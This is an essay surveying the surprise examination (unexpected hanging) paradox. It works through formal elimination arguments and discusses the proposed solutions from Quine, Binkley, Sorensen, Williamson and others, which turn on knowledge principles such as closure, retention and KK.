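# The surprise examination and related paradoxes of predicting one's own knowledge

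## The surprise examination and the argument from the last day backwards

The surprise examination paradox is a puzzle about what a person can work out from his own future knowledge. Philosophers also call it the prediction paradox, and many mathematicians know it as the unexpected hanging. In every version, somebody announces that an event will happen within a range of days and that the person concerned will not know the day beforehand. That person then argues, by steps that each seem sound, that no such event is possible. The event happens anyway, and it surprises him.

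In the school version, a teacher tells her class that there will be an examination next week and that it will be a surprise. The students reason that it cannot come on the last day, because if it had not happened by the night before, they would know it was coming. The day before then becomes the last one available, so the same argument rules it out. They work back to the start of the week, conclude that there can be no surprise examination, and are surprised when it comes on Wednesday. In the hangman version, as told by Sorensen (1982) in *Moore's Problem and the Prediction Paradox*, a judge sentences a man to hang at noon on one of the next seven days and orders that he not know which day until that morning. The prisoner rules out all seven days by the same argument, but the hangman still comes for him.

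Here, an event counts as a surprise if the student did not know the evening before that it would happen that day. Looser senses of the word produce no puzzle. An examination given without warning is ordinarily called a surprise, but, as Kim and Vasudevan point out in *How to Expect a Surprising Exam*, a teacher could give one on the last day of class to a student who fully expected it. The student also does not have to be startled. He may have guessed the right day, or dreaded it all week, and the examination is still a surprise if he did not know.

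### The argument in steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* shows the whole structure of the argument with a short week. The class meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, so the three eves are Sunday, Tuesday and Thursday. The student reasons on Sunday evening. Several of his steps predict what he himself will later know, and the list marks each of these self-predictions.

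1. Suppose that the test falls on Friday.
2. (Self-prediction) On Thursday evening I shall remember that there was no test on Monday or Wednesday.
3. (Self-prediction) On Thursday evening I shall still know, from the announcement, that there is a test on one of the three days.
4. (Self-prediction) I shall put these two facts together, and so I shall know on Thursday evening that the test is on Friday.
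5. A test that I know of on its eve is no surprise. The teacher promised a surprise, so the test is not on Friday.
6. Suppose, then, that it falls on Wednesday.
7. (Self-prediction) On Tuesday evening I shall remember that there was no test on Monday.
8. (Self-prediction) On Tuesday evening I shall still know the announcement, and by going through steps 1 to 5 again I shall know that Friday is out.
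9. (Self-prediction) I shall therefore know on Tuesday evening that the test is on Wednesday.
10. That would be no surprise either, so the test is not on Wednesday.
11. Suppose, finally, that it falls on Monday. I know already, this Sunday evening, that Wednesday and Friday are out, so I know that the test is tomorrow, and again it is no surprise.
12. No day remains. The teacher cannot give a surprise test.

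This is the elimination argument. Six of its twelve steps are forecasts by the student about himself. Step 8 is more demanding than it looks, because on Sunday the student has to predict a forecast that he will make on Tuesday evening about Thursday, which he needs in order to rule out Friday. Step 11 contains no forecast, since Sunday evening is the present, but it relies on everything that the earlier eliminations assumed.

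The student's argument must be wrong somewhere, because teachers do give announced surprise tests, and if this teacher picks Wednesday, the student will not have known it on Tuesday. A student who has talked himself out of expecting any test is bound to be surprised by one, but that explains only why this particular student is surprised. It leaves open the possibility that a student can be surprised only if he stops believing his teacher, which Kim and Vasudevan regard as no less absurd than the original conclusion. They therefore think a solution must explain how a student clever enough to notice any inconsistency can accept that he will have a surprise examination, and then have one.

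### What the student assumes about knowledge

Let Dᵢ mean that the event is on day i, and let KᵢP mean that the student knows P on the eve of day i. The event is a surprise on day i when Dᵢ is true and KᵢDᵢ is false. For the three-day week, the announcement, A, is that exactly one of D₁, D₂ and D₃ is true, and that KᵢDᵢ is false for whichever Dᵢ is true.

Four principles about knowledge do most of the work in the argument and in the discussion of it.

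Factivity is the principle that whatever a person knows is true (if KᵢP, then P). If a man is sure that the bank is open but finds it shut, he only believed that it was open and did not know it.

Closure is the principle that people know whatever follows logically from what they know. If someone knows that her keys are either in her coat or on the table, and knows that they are not in her coat, then she knows that they are on the table. Without restriction the principle is too strong, since nobody knows every consequence of what they know, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits it to conclusions the person has competently deduced. The student needs it only for a few short inferences that he has already gone through. The logicians David Kaplan and Richard Montague, whose 1960 paper Sorensen summarises, thought that one could hardly deny him those inferences.

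Retention is the principle that a person who knows something on one day still knows it on every later day: if KᵢP, then KⱼP for every later day j. A traveller who learns on Monday that Friday's train leaves at nine still knows it on Thursday. But people forget things and come across reasons to doubt what they once knew.

According to the KK principle, whoever knows something also knows that he knows it (if KᵢP, then KᵢKᵢP). The principle is much less secure than factivity, because there seem to be counterexamples. A pupil who once learned the date of a battle, and now writes it down correctly while convinced that he is guessing, arguably knows the date without knowing that he does.

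With these we can state how much each elimination assumes. Chow (1998), in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, works through a two-day week, and his method carries over to three days. Like him, we add a clause on memory to the announcement, which says that if the exam is not held on an earlier day, the student will later know that it was not.

To exclude day 3, assume K₃A, that the student still knows the announcement A on the eve of day 3, and suppose D₃, that the exam is on day 3. By factivity A is true, so by its memory clause he knows that the exam was not on day 1 or 2. He also knows from A that it is on one of the three days, so by closure he knows D₃. But if A and D₃ are both true, he does not know D₃ on that eve, which is a contradiction. So if K₃A, then D₃ is false.

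Excluding day 2 requires a stronger assumption. On the eve of day 2 the student has to know that D₃ is false, and he can infer this from the reasoning just given only if he knows that he will know on the last eve that the announcement is true. The assumption is therefore K₂K₃A. For day 1 it is K₁K₂K₃A, which means he knows on Sunday that he will know on Tuesday that he will know on Thursday that the announcement is true. Each extra day adds another layer of knowledge. The student must also know the principles themselves, since he has to foresee that he will apply them later.

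Arguments for these nested knowledge claims usually rely on retention and the KK principle. Suppose that the student knows A on Sunday. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows it. If he also knows that he retains what he knows, he can infer that he will know A on Tuesday, which gives K₁K₂A. Repeating the reasoning from Tuesday's point of view adds the Thursday layer. For the two-day case, Chow shows that K₁K₂A contradicts the combination of factivity, closure, and the assumption that the student knows all logical truths, among which Chow counts factivity. The contradiction does not depend on how K₁K₂A is derived, so someone who doubts the KK principle has a reason to doubt one derivation but would still have to show that there is no other.

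### Inevitable and promised events

*The unexpected egg*, a short logic exercise from the University of Toronto, describes two boxes, one red and one blue, with an egg in one of them. You must open the red box first, and you have been told that you will not know where the egg is until you open the box that holds it. You reason that if the red box were empty, you would know the egg was in the blue box before opening it, so the egg cannot be there. It must then be in the red box, but you now know that without looking, so it cannot be there either. You open the boxes and find the egg in one of them, unexpectedly.

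In the egg example, it is settled that one of the boxes contains an egg, whatever one makes of the further remark about what you will know. The school test is only promised, so the student has no reason beyond the teacher's announcement to think that there will be a test at all.

The difference appears on the last day. Once you have found the red box empty, you know the egg is in the blue one, no matter how little you trust the person who set the puzzle. So if the egg is in the blue box, the remark about your ignorance is false. The person hiding the egg can make it true only by putting the egg in the red box.

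A teacher's promise of a test does not guarantee that there will be one. Suppose there has been no test by Thursday evening. The student has only his teacher's word that there will be a test and that he will not know the day. If he knows that the test is coming, he knows it will be on Friday, and the second part of what she told him is false. He may well begin to wonder whether she has forgotten or changed her mind. But if he seriously doubts that there will be a test, he does not know that there will be one on Friday, and when she gives it, it is a surprise, as she said. The student therefore could not safely rule out Friday. W. V. O. Quine based his 1953 reply on this point.

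The metaphysician Paul Weiss had tried to close part of the gap the year before. He objected that in the earlier story the person in charge could cancel the event, so the audience might predict that it would not happen. In his version, which Sorensen quotes, the headmaster says that an unbreakable rule of the school requires an examination on an unexpected day.

An objection based on the student's doubts about whether there will be a test therefore cannot be the whole answer, because the egg argument survives it. The searcher is right that an egg in the last box would be no surprise, yet he still ends by proving that there is no egg. To rule out the blue box in advance, he must assume that he was told the truth about his own ignorance. The student needs the same assumption, but also relies on the announcement for the claim that there will be a test.

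### Where the puzzle came from

Chow thinks the earliest variant is probably the surprise drill of Lennart Ekbom, a Swedish mathematician. In it, the civil-defence authorities in wartime Sweden announce that an exercise will take place one day the following week and that the day will be a surprise. Quine recalled that the puzzle had some currency from 1943 onward. The pattern of reasoning is older and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, appears in German folktales going back to 1756.

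D. J. O'Connor's "Pragmatic Paradoxes" (1948) was the first discussion of the paradox in a philosophical journal. In its example, the commander of a camp announces on a Saturday evening that a "Class A blackout" will take place during the coming week, and defines it as an exercise that the participants cannot know about before six o'clock on the evening when it takes place. O'Connor thought the elimination argument correct. He held that the definition was consistent but the announcement was self-defeating, like the sentence "I am not speaking now", which involves no contradiction and yet "could not conceivably be true in any circumstances". On this view, a commander who wants a surprise exercise should not announce it. L. Jonathan Cohen agreed in 1950 that the public announcement made itself false. Peter Alexander argued in the same year that there was no paradox. He soon persuaded O'Connor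 that anyone who declares an intention means that he will carry it out if he can, and that the commander had attached a condition that could not be met.

Oddly, nobody in these exchanges mentioned the blackout actually happening. According to Kim and Vasudevan, Michael Scriven was apparently the first to acknowledge, in "Paradoxical Announcements" (1951), that the blackout could still be a surprise despite the announcement. Scriven distinguished a plain statement about the future from what he called an ordainment, a guarantee like the one a theatre gives when it publishes its performance dates. An announcement of a Class A blackout for next Saturday is useless as a guarantee to the participants, because it fixes the date and also requires that they not know it. Since they can properly conclude nothing from it, they will not know about a Saturday blackout in advance, and the announcement will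 turn out true as a plain statement. Scriven extended this argument to the whole week. The announcement fails as a guarantee for each night in turn, so any blackout that takes place is a Class A blackout. This gave the puzzle its present form, in which both the argument against the surprise and the fact that the surprise can happen have to be taken seriously.

Martin Gardner brought the paradox to a wide public in his March 1963 *Scientific American* column about a man condemned to be hanged. Chow credits Quine and Gardner with making the hanging the version that mathematicians know best.

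### What would count as a solution

By 1998 nearly a hundred papers had appeared on the puzzle. Chow complains that one after another dismissed all the earlier work and offered its own simple solution. He calls this the meta-paradox. Most people who think about the student's argument find the mistake to their own satisfaction, usually with little trouble, but specialists have not agreed even on how to state the problem. The principles they have proposed giving up include closure, the KK principle and the law of bivalence, by which every proposition is either true or false.

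Chow's explanation is that many authors try to resolve the paradox without a clear idea of what that involves. He proposes two steps. The first is to state the argument exactly, by defining the unclear terms and writing out every assumption and inference. The second is to find the faulty assumption or inference. Sometimes the first step is enough, as when the definitions show that the argument uses one word in two senses.

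People can disagree at either step without anyone having made a mistake, because the original story is vague and can be made precise in different ways. What Chow calls the logical school takes "surprise" to mean that the students cannot deduce the date, and leaves knowledge out of it. The epistemological school explicitly includes knowledge, belief and memory in the argument. Each school has accused the other of evading the problem. Chow thinks both approaches are reasonable, and he doubts that there is an objective answer as to which one captures the essence of the story. Critics can challenge a formal version by finding a variant that it does not cover, as Sorensen did with a line of students who must reason about one another instead of about their later selves. But a defender can always reply that the variant is a different paradox.

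At the second step, the error may not lie in any single assumption. The assumptions behind the elimination argument are jointly inconsistent, and giving up any one of them removes the contradiction. One author drops the assumption that the student knows the announcement is true, another drops the assumption that he is confident he will still know it later in the week, and both solutions work. Chow considers it enough to show which assumptions are incompatible. He finds the question of which one to reject interesting as a question about knowledge, but thinks the paradox can be resolved without answering it.

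That fairly explains why the argument fails, and it makes most of the disputes in the literature look unnecessary. It helps the student less, because he cannot accept all the assumptions and must decide which of them is false in his own case to know what to expect on Sunday evening.

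## Whether the student can know the announcement

Suppose the week has only one day. On Sunday evening the teacher tells the student that there will be an exam tomorrow and that he does not know it. In symbols, she has told him that D₁ is true and K₁D₁ is false. She may well be right, for instance if she has already printed the exam and he thinks she is joking. But a four-line proof shows that he cannot know she is right, however honest she is.

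1. Suppose that he knows what she said: K₁(D₁ and not K₁D₁).
2. By closure, he knows the first half of it, that there is an exam tomorrow: K₁D₁.
3. By factivity, all of it is true, including the second half: not K₁D₁.
4. Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, so he does not know what she said.

The proof still works if any other statement replaces D₁. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this general result to a referee's report that the logician Alonzo Church wrote in 1945. The result applies only to the person said not to know the statement, so a colleague of the teacher can know both that there is an exam tomorrow and that the student does not know it.

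G. E. Moore had pointed out a similar oddity in sentences like "It is raining but I do not believe it". The sentence could be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it, yet it is absurd for him to say it. Someone else can say the same thing about him without absurdity, and he can say it himself in the past tense ("it was raining but I did not believe it"). The one-day announcement has this form once the student repeats it to himself as "There is an exam tomorrow but I do not know it".

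Belief is not factive, however, so we cannot use line 3 of the proof for Moore's sentence. Someone who believed the sentence would also believe that it is raining, which would make his belief in the whole sentence false, but people can hold false beliefs. To find a contradiction among his beliefs, we have to add that he is aware of what he believes. He then believes both that he believes it is raining and that he does not believe it. The logician Jaakko Hintikka argued that for this sort of reason a perfect logician could not believe Moore's sentence, although it is consistent.

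### Quine's reply

Quine's 1953 paper, "On a So-called Paradox", discusses the hanging with seven possible days and uses a one-day case to attack the first elimination. In the one-day case, the judge tells the prisoner that he will be hanged at noon tomorrow and will not know it in advance. In the passage that Sorensen quotes, Quine has the prisoner distinguish four cases: he will be hanged and knows it, he will be spared and knows it, he will be spared and does not know it, or he will be hanged and does not know it. The prisoner knows neither that he will be hanged nor that he will be spared, which leaves the last two cases, and in the last the judge's decree comes true. So he should not accuse the judge of contradicting himself, but "suspend judgement and hope for the best".

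Quine gave the same diagnosis of the longer versions. The student assumes that he knows the announcement and derives a contradiction. This entitles him to conclude only that he does not know the announcement, but he concludes that it is false. If he does not know it, he cannot rule out any of the days, and an exam on any of them will surprise him. Weiss had also denied that the student knows the announcement, because he thought statements about what a free person will do are neither true nor false until she does it. Quine accepted Weiss's conclusion but rejected his reason. He thought that it is already true or false that the exam will be on Wednesday, and that the student does not know which.

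The obvious objection is that people can learn things by being told. Students know which topics their teacher will lecture on and how she will grade because she tells them, and the announcement of a surprise exam seems no different. A student who missed the announcement is worse off than his classmates, who know they have to start revising. Ardon Lyon complained that by Quine's standard nobody could know anything about the future. If the student cannot know about the exam because the teacher might fall ill or change her mind, he cannot know that there will be lectures next week either. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares Quine's solution to killing a fly with a cannon.

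Quine might not have minded, since in *Quiddities* (1987) he recommended giving up the notion of knowledge "as a bad job" and speaking instead of true beliefs that people hold more or less firmly. But giving up the notion would not remove the puzzle, because we can also state it in terms of what it is rational to believe.

Lyon's complaint does not apply to the one-day case. The four-line proof involves no doubts about the future or the teacher's honesty, and the student's ignorance follows from what she told him. With more days, the elimination argument alone does not establish Quine's conclusion. As Chow's two-day derivation showed, the contradiction comes from K₁K₂A, the assumption that the student knows on Sunday that he will still know the announcement on the second eve. If K₁K₂A is false, it follows that K₁A is false only with a further principle about what the student will know later,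 such as retention together with the KK principle.

*On Two Versions of 'the Surprise Examination Paradox'* (2013) comes close to Quine's position. It constructs a valid argument from the student's reasoning and holds that no paradox results, because the argument refutes only the claim that he knows on the first morning that the teacher's announcement will be fulfilled. But when the week has more than one day, any valid argument that he lacks this knowledge needs a premise about what he knows later, and anyone who thinks he knows on Sunday that the announcement is true will reject that premise.

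### Binkley's perfect logician

Robert Binkley supplied such a premise in "The Surprise Examination in Modal Logic" (1968), which is about belief. His student is an ideal reasoner who has consistent beliefs, believes everything that follows from them, forgets nothing, and is aware of all this about himself. Binkley inferred that if such a student believes something, he also believes that he will keep believing it.

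Suppose the week has two days, and the announcement is now that the exam will be on one of them and that the student will not believe, on the eve of the exam, that it is the next day. If there has been no exam by the eve of the second day and he still believes the announcement, he must believe that there is an exam tomorrow and that he does not believe there is one. This is Moore's sentence again, and an ideal reasoner cannot believe it.

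If the student believes the announcement on Sunday, then by Binkley's principle he expects to still believe it on the eve of day 2. He therefore thinks that if day 1 passes without an exam, he will believe that the exam is on day 2, and it will not surprise him. Since he believes that the exam will be a surprise, he concludes that it is on day 1. But the announcement also implies that if the exam is on day 1, he does not believe on Sunday that it is. So he is committed on Sunday to believing "The exam is tomorrow but I do not believe it". The same argument extends to longer weeks with more steps, and Binkley concluded that an ideal reasoner could never believe the announcement.

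This gives Quine's view a much better foundation, because it explains what is special about this announcement without relying on a general distrust of teachers. It still implies that the most rational students learn nothing from being told about the exam, which is hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia also objects that the student who disbelieves the announcement on the evening before the last day is only a hypothetical future self, since the teacher may well give the exam earlier. On Sunday the real student has no reason to defer to opinions he would hold only in circumstances that may never arise.

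I think the trouble is already visible in Binkley's treatment of the last eve.

An ideal reasoner can work out on Sunday that he would have to stop believing the announcement if there had been no exam by the evening before the last possible day. He should therefore not expect to keep believing it in every case. Binkley kept the principle that an ideal reasoner who believes something now expects to believe it later, and concluded that the student does not believe the announcement on Sunday. Keeping the Sunday belief and giving up the principle is at least as reasonable.

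### Known on Sunday, lost on the last eve

In "The Paradox of the Unexpected Examination" (1977), Crispin Wright and Aidan Sudbury held that the students can reasonably believe the announcement at the start of the week, but could not if only the last day were left. On their view, the elimination argument fails because it assumes that the students would still believe on the eve of the last day what they believed on Sunday. A later article, *The Easy Examination Paradox*, draws on their points and on Quine's, and judges that Wright and Sudbury had found roughly the right elements of a solution but not how to combine them.

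Sorensen's account explains why the student has to give up the belief. He calls a consistent proposition a blindspot for a person at a time if that person cannot know it then. The one-day announcement is a blindspot for the student on the eve of the exam, though not for the teacher's colleagues. A proposition can also become a blindspot, or stop being one, over time. On Sunday a man might have good evidence for "The security code is 390524, but on Friday I will not believe it". On Friday he can no longer accept it, even if he has forgotten nothing.

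The announcement for a whole week consists of several blindspots joined by "or": either the exam is on Monday and the student does not know it beforehand, or it is on Wednesday and he does not know it beforehand, and so on. People can know such a statement without being able to know any of its parts. For example, anyone can know that either the number of stars is even and he does not know it, or the number is odd and he does not know it.

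The same announcement implies that if there is no exam before the last day, then there is one on the last day and the student does not know it beforehand. Sorensen calls such a statement a conditional blindspot. Usually, someone who knows that if P then Q, and then learns P, can infer Q. Here the student may know the conditional on Sunday, but if he learns that there has been no exam before the last day, he has to give up the conditional rather than infer its consequent, because he cannot know the consequent.

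We can check that this is consistent for a two-day week. Suppose that on Sunday the student knows there will be an exam but has no idea which day. Then an exam on day 1 would be a surprise. Suppose also that if day 1 passes without an exam, he will begin to doubt whether there will be one at all. Then an exam on day 2 would be a surprise too. The announcement is true in both of the cases he has to consider on Sunday, so he can know then that it is true. This breaks neither closure nor factivity. K₁A is true, but K₁K₂A is false, because if the exam is on day 2, he will not know on the eve of day 2 that the announcement is true.

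The drawback of the view is that a careful student can lose knowledge by learning something true. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had argued that this happens in ordinary life. You know that your car is in the car park, so you can infer that any report to the contrary would be misleading. But if a reliable colleague tells you that he saw a car just like yours being towed away, you cannot dismiss his report on that ground, because you may no longer know where your car is. The student on the eve of the last day has likewise learned that there has been no exam so far. The comparison is imperfect, because the colleague's report is evidence that the car has gone, while a few days without an exam need not be evidence that the teacher is unreliable. The student gives up the announcement because all that remains of it is a claim he cannot know.

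The two-day example relied on the student coming to doubt that there would be an exam. The searcher with two boxes cannot doubt that there is an egg. If he knew from the start that the remark about his ignorance was true, he could use the elimination argument to infer, before opening either box, that the egg is in the red one. That would contradict the remark, so he never knew that it was true. Quine's answer is therefore exactly right in this case, where the event is inevitable.

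Adding a third box changes the result and tests how much of Sorensen's view one is willing to accept. The searcher can now know the remark at the start and infer that the egg is not in the third box. If he finds the first box empty, two are left, and by the argument just given he can no longer know the remark, so he loses his reason for excluding the third box. He therefore starts out knowing that the egg is in the first or second box, finds the first empty, and yet does not know that it is in the second. Closure and factivity permit this, but it is much odder than a student's growing doubts about a late exam.

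### An exam on the last day

Suppose the student reaches the evening before the last possible exam day without an exam. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the teacher can still surprise him, because waiting so long makes him lose his knowledge of the announcement. But this does not follow from the four-line proof, which shows only that he cannot know both halves of the announcement together. He might give up only the half about surprise. He would then still know that there would be an exam, so it would not surprise him.

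Whether the student still expects an exam on the evening before the last possible day depends on his other reasons for expecting one. Weiss's unbreakable school rule, if the students know of it independently of the headmaster's announcement, would leave them certain that evening that an exam was coming, and they would have to give up the claim that it will be a surprise. A promise alone gives less assurance, since a student who cannot believe everything the teacher said has some reason to doubt the rest. How much he should doubt depends on the teacher. If she has given an exam every term for twenty years, he may reasonably conclude that she will give this one too and has only misjudged whether it will surprise him. If she cares more about the surprise than the exam, she may prefer to cancel it.

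J. A. Wright reads the announcement as saying that the teacher plans an exam for one of the days but will cancel it if anyone actually predicts it that morning. The students cannot be certain that one of them will predict it, so they cannot be certain that she will avoid the last day. This blocks the elimination argument, but it does so by changing what the teacher promised.

J. M. Chapman and R. J. Butler argued that an exam on the last day could be a surprise without any change to the announcement. If there has been no exam by the evening before the last day, the students can deduce from the announcement both that there will be an exam the next day and that there will not. They can't use either deduction to predict what will happen, so an exam would be unexpected. This argument is convincing if the announcement is the students' only evidence. But a student who has another good reason to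 expect an exam can rely on that and ignore the contradictory deductions.

Lyon thought that a sensible person would take the teacher to mean that the exam will be a surprise unless it comes on the last day. On that reading, the elimination argument cannot start. G. C. Nerlich replied with the example of the emergency stop in a driving test. The examiner must surprise the candidate, and may not let the order to stop become expected even at the end of the test. People do promise surprises without Lyon's exception, and examiners manage to keep such promises.

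"The Solution to the Surprise Exam Paradox" (2009), by Ken Levy, focuses on the last day. Levy attacks the first elimination, which he calls the No Friday Argument, by combining three replies from the earlier literature, including Wright and Sudbury's and the one based on blindspots. He thinks each reply is correct but gives only part of the solution. If an exam on Friday can be a surprise, the student has no reason to exclude Friday, and unless he can exclude Friday he cannot exclude any earlier day.

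Levy's objection works well when the student has only the teacher's promise, but not in the egg case, because an egg in the last box would not surprise the searcher.

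## Whether the student can count on what he will know later

Suppose the student does know on Sunday that the announcement is true. The elimination argument also requires him to know on Sunday what he will know later in the week. A two-day derivation that Chow takes from Sorensen's "Conditional Blindspots and the Knowledge Squeeze" (1984) shows exactly where the student relies on this.

The announcement A now has three clauses:

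- (a) D₁ or D₂. The exam is on one of the two days.
- (b) If D₁, then not K₁D₁. An exam on day 1 is a surprise.
- (c) If D₂, then not K₂D₂, and K₂(not D₁). An exam on day 2 is a surprise, and the student knows on its eve that there was none on day 1.

We start on the second eve and suppose that he knows A then.

1. Suppose K₂A.
2. K₂(D₁ or D₂), by closure from 1.
3. Suppose D₂.
4. A, by factivity from 1.
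5. Not K₂D₂, and K₂(not D₁), by clause (c) from 3 and 4.
6. K₂D₂, by closure from 2 and 5.
7. Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other. So if K₂A, then not D₂.

Now we go back to the first eve.

8. K₁(if K₂A, then not D₂), because the student knows the principles behind lines 1 to 7 and can go through the proof himself.
9. Suppose K₁K₂A.
10. K₁(not D₂), by closure from 8 and 9.
11. K₁(if K₂A, then A), because the student knows that knowledge is factive.
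12. K₁A, by closure from 9 and 11.
13. K₁D₁, by closure from 10 and 12, since A includes clause (a).
14. A and D₁, by factivity from 12 and 13.
15. Not K₁D₁, by clause (b) from 14.
16. Lines 13 and 15 contradict each other. So K₁K₂A is false.

Retention and the KK principle are the usual support for line 9, though neither appears in any of these lines. Anyone who thinks that the student knows A on Sunday can therefore avoid the contradiction by denying either that he knows that he knows it or that this knowledge is sure to last. For lines 8 and 11, knowledge must be factive, and the student must also know on Sunday that whatever he knows on the second eve will be true.

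Most of the remaining steps, at lines 2, 6, 10, 12 and 13, rely on closure. Immerman (2017), in *Question closure to solve the surprise test*, thinks the argument fails there. He offers counterexamples to closure even when it is limited to competent deductions, a version that the philosopher Timothy Williamson and others accept. But a principle can have exceptions and still hold in a particular case. At line 6 the student knows that the exam is on day 1 or day 2, knows that it was not on day 1, and concludes that it is on day 2. It is hard to see how that deduction could fail.

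### Losing knowledge without forgetting

In *Surprise, surprise*, Murzi, Eichhorn and Mayr (2021) blame the paradox on retention, which they prove fails in some cases. Suppose the exam is on Friday of a five-day week and the student knows the announcement on Sunday.

1. By retention, he still knows on Thursday evening that the announcement is true.
2. He also knows on Thursday evening that there has been no exam so far.
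3. By closure, he knows that there is an exam on Friday and that he does not know it: K₅(D₅ and not K₅D₅).
4. This is impossible, by the same four-line proof that applied to the one-day week.

As in Sorensen's account, the student no longer knows that the announcement is true, because days have passed without an exam, although he can still repeat it word for word.

In a 1972 lecture, the logician Saul Kripke had also rejected retention, but for a different reason. He thought the student begins to doubt the announcement as the days pass without an exam. Murzi and colleagues object that a few such days should not make anyone doubt a teacher known to be reliable. In their view, the student loses his knowledge no matter how much he trusts her.

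Kripke's doubts still matter, however, because the proof lets the student give up the half of the announcement about surprise and keep the other. Murzi and colleagues reply that this would be arbitrary, since he learned both halves from the same person at the same time. Their reply is reasonable when he has only the teacher's word. They concede that one can change the story to give the student more reason to believe one half.

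They also give a formal model in which retention fails and all the other principles hold. It contains two possibilities, an exam on Friday and no exam at all. Until Wednesday evening the student can exclude the second possibility, but on Thursday evening he no longer can. The model proves that the other principles are consistent, but it is a rather odd picture of the student, who knows from the start that the exam is on Friday and stops knowing it just before it happens. The earlier two-day example, in which he has no idea on Sunday which day the exam will be, is more realistic and makes the same logical point.

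Murzi and colleagues conclude that the KK principle is not at fault. The student relies on retention to rule out Friday before he uses KK, and this is a mistake because the exam may well be on Friday. Rejecting KK would not correct it.

But their proof shows only that three things cannot all be true: the student knows on Sunday that the announcement is true, he retains what he knows, and the exam is on the last day. Someone who wants to keep retention could say that if the exam is on the last day, the student did not know on Sunday that the announcement was true.

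Here is how that would work in a two-day week. If the exam is on day 1, the student knows on Sunday that there will be an exam, but not on which day. If it is on day 2, he does not know on Sunday that there will be an exam at all, and he still does not know it on the eve of day 2. Either way, he loses no knowledge and the exam surprises him. If the exam is on day 1, he also knows on Sunday that the announcement is true. But he does not know that he knows this, because for all he knows the exam is on day 2, in which case he would not know it. So the KK principle fails even though retention holds.

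The drawback is that two classes could hear the same words from equally honest teachers, and only the class with the earlier exam would know that they were true. Murzi and colleagues regard any denial that the student knows on Sunday that the announcement is true as scepticism about testimony. This version is much milder than Quine's, since it affects only students whose exam is on the last day, but it still needs an independent reason to think that what people know can depend on the facts in this way.

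### The glimpse of the calendar

Williamson offers such a reason in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). In a story that Murzi and colleagues quote from the book, a teacher rings all her exam dates on the calendar in her office. At the beginning of term, her pupils glimpse the calendar from a distance. They can tell that there is only one ring and that it is not very near the end of term, but not much more.

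From that distance, neighbouring dates look almost the same. If the exam were on day 20, the pupils could not tell that it was not on day 21. In general, if it is on day i, they do not know now that it is not on day i + 1. Williamson calls this a margin for error in their knowledge. The pupils are aware of this limitation, so they can infer that if they know now that the exam is not on day i + 1, then it is not on day i.

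They know from the glimpse that the exam is not on the last day, and they know that they know this, by the KK principle. They then infer from the margin for error, by closure, that the exam is not on the day before. They know that they know this too, again by KK, so they can exclude the day before that, and so on back to the first day of term. But they saw a ring on the calendar, so one of the principles must be wrong.

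Williamson rejects the KK principle, which says that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. To know that the exam is not on a certain day, the pupils need a margin between that day and the real date. To know that they know it, they must add a second margin, and each further layer of knowledge requires another. The glimpse leaves room for only a limited number of margins, so at some point they know that the exam is not on a certain day without knowing that they know it.

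He describes eight puzzles of this kind and four like the surprise examination, and argues that all twelve are so similar that we should look for a common error. He agrees that the students in the original puzzle will have lost their knowledge of the announcement by the last morning. But he thinks this explanation is incomplete, because the pupils in the glimpse do all their reasoning at the beginning of term and don't rely on what they will know later.

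Murzi and colleagues doubt that the two puzzles are so similar. In the glimpse, the pupils can see that the exam is not on the last day, and only the later steps of their reasoning are open to question. In the surprise examination, the student has to argue that the exam is not on the last day, and Murzi and colleagues think he already goes wrong there. The glimpse also does not rely on retention, and the surprise examination does not rely on a margin for error.

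I would add the two-day example in which the student can know on Sunday that the announcement is true, whichever day the exam is on, and begins to doubt it only after day 1 has passed.

In this example, we can suppose that the student always knows what he knows, and the elimination argument still fails. So its failure does not depend on KK being false, even if Williamson is right about the calendar. But the version in which KK fails and retention holds is also consistent, so the surprise examination cannot by itself prove that KK is true.

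The margin for error is also controversial. Murzi and colleagues imagine that the pupils glimpse a calendar and see that the exam is between Tuesday and Thursday of the next week. The pupils would then know that it is not on Friday, although it could well be on Thursday, which contradicts the margin for error. Williamson could answer that if the exam is on Thursday, a blurred view of the calendar does not let them know that it is not on Friday. The example assumes that the glimpse gives them a sharp boundary, which he denies.

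Stewart Cohen and Juan Comesaña give a more careful version of the objection. Suppose the calendar makes the exam look about five days from the end of term, and this lets the pupils know it is between three and seven days from the end. If it is actually three days from the end, they know it is not two, and the margin for error fails. The real date may not be at the edge of that range, but the pupils cannot know this. So even if the margin for error holds in their case, they cannot know that it does, and they cannot use it to eliminate any days. Williamson replied that knowledge right up to such an edge is implausible. Cohen and Comesaña answered that their model allows it but makes it very unlikely.

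Assaf Sharon and Levi Spectre made a different objection in 2008. A pupil who knows how poor his eyesight is knows a limit on what he can learn from the glimpse. After he eliminates the first day, however, some of his knowledge comes from inference. That limit does not apply to inferred knowledge, so he cannot go on eliminating days.

### An elimination that runs forwards

Pitcovski and Spectre, in *If You Don't Know That You Know, You Could Be Surprised*, agree with the usual view that the student in the original puzzle is mistaken about what he will know later. But they reject the KK principle because of a new puzzle that does not depend on poor eyesight or the passing of time.

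Before a long semester begins, everyone knows that a school rule forbids an exam on the first day. The teacher announces that there will be exactly one exam, and that it will not fall on the day after any day that the students now know is not the exam day. A student knows that the exam is not on day 1, so she concludes that it is not on day 2. She reasons that she now knows this too, so the exam is not on day 3. She continues in this way until she has ruled out the whole semester.

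But the teacher has drawn the date by lot, and it is day 60. He knows that the students cannot rule out day 59, so what he told them is true.

Pitcovski and Spectre work out how many layers of knowledge the student needs at each step. The rule excludes day 1, and since she knows the rule, the announcement excludes day 2. To know that the exam is not on day 2, she must know that she knows it is not on day 1, which is easy enough because the rule is public. The announcement then excludes day 3, but to know this she must know that she knows the exam is not on day 2. Since she worked that out from the announcement, she must also know that she knows the announcement, and she needs another layer of knowledge about the rule. To know that the exam is not on day 60, she would need sixty layers of knowledge about the rule and fifty-nine about the announcement. The KK principle gives her all of them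 automatically. Without it, the argument stops after a few days.

This argument concerns only what she knows before the semester begins, so it does not depend on retention. One could still block it by giving up closure, but Pitcovski and Spectre think that this would not explain why her reasoning becomes less convincing with each day she rules out. If closure were at fault, every step would be equally bad, whereas on their view each step requires more knowledge than the one before. Denying that she can combine separate pieces of knowledge would not help much, because if she knew the rule and the announcement as a single conjunction, she could reach the same conclusion from that one premise.

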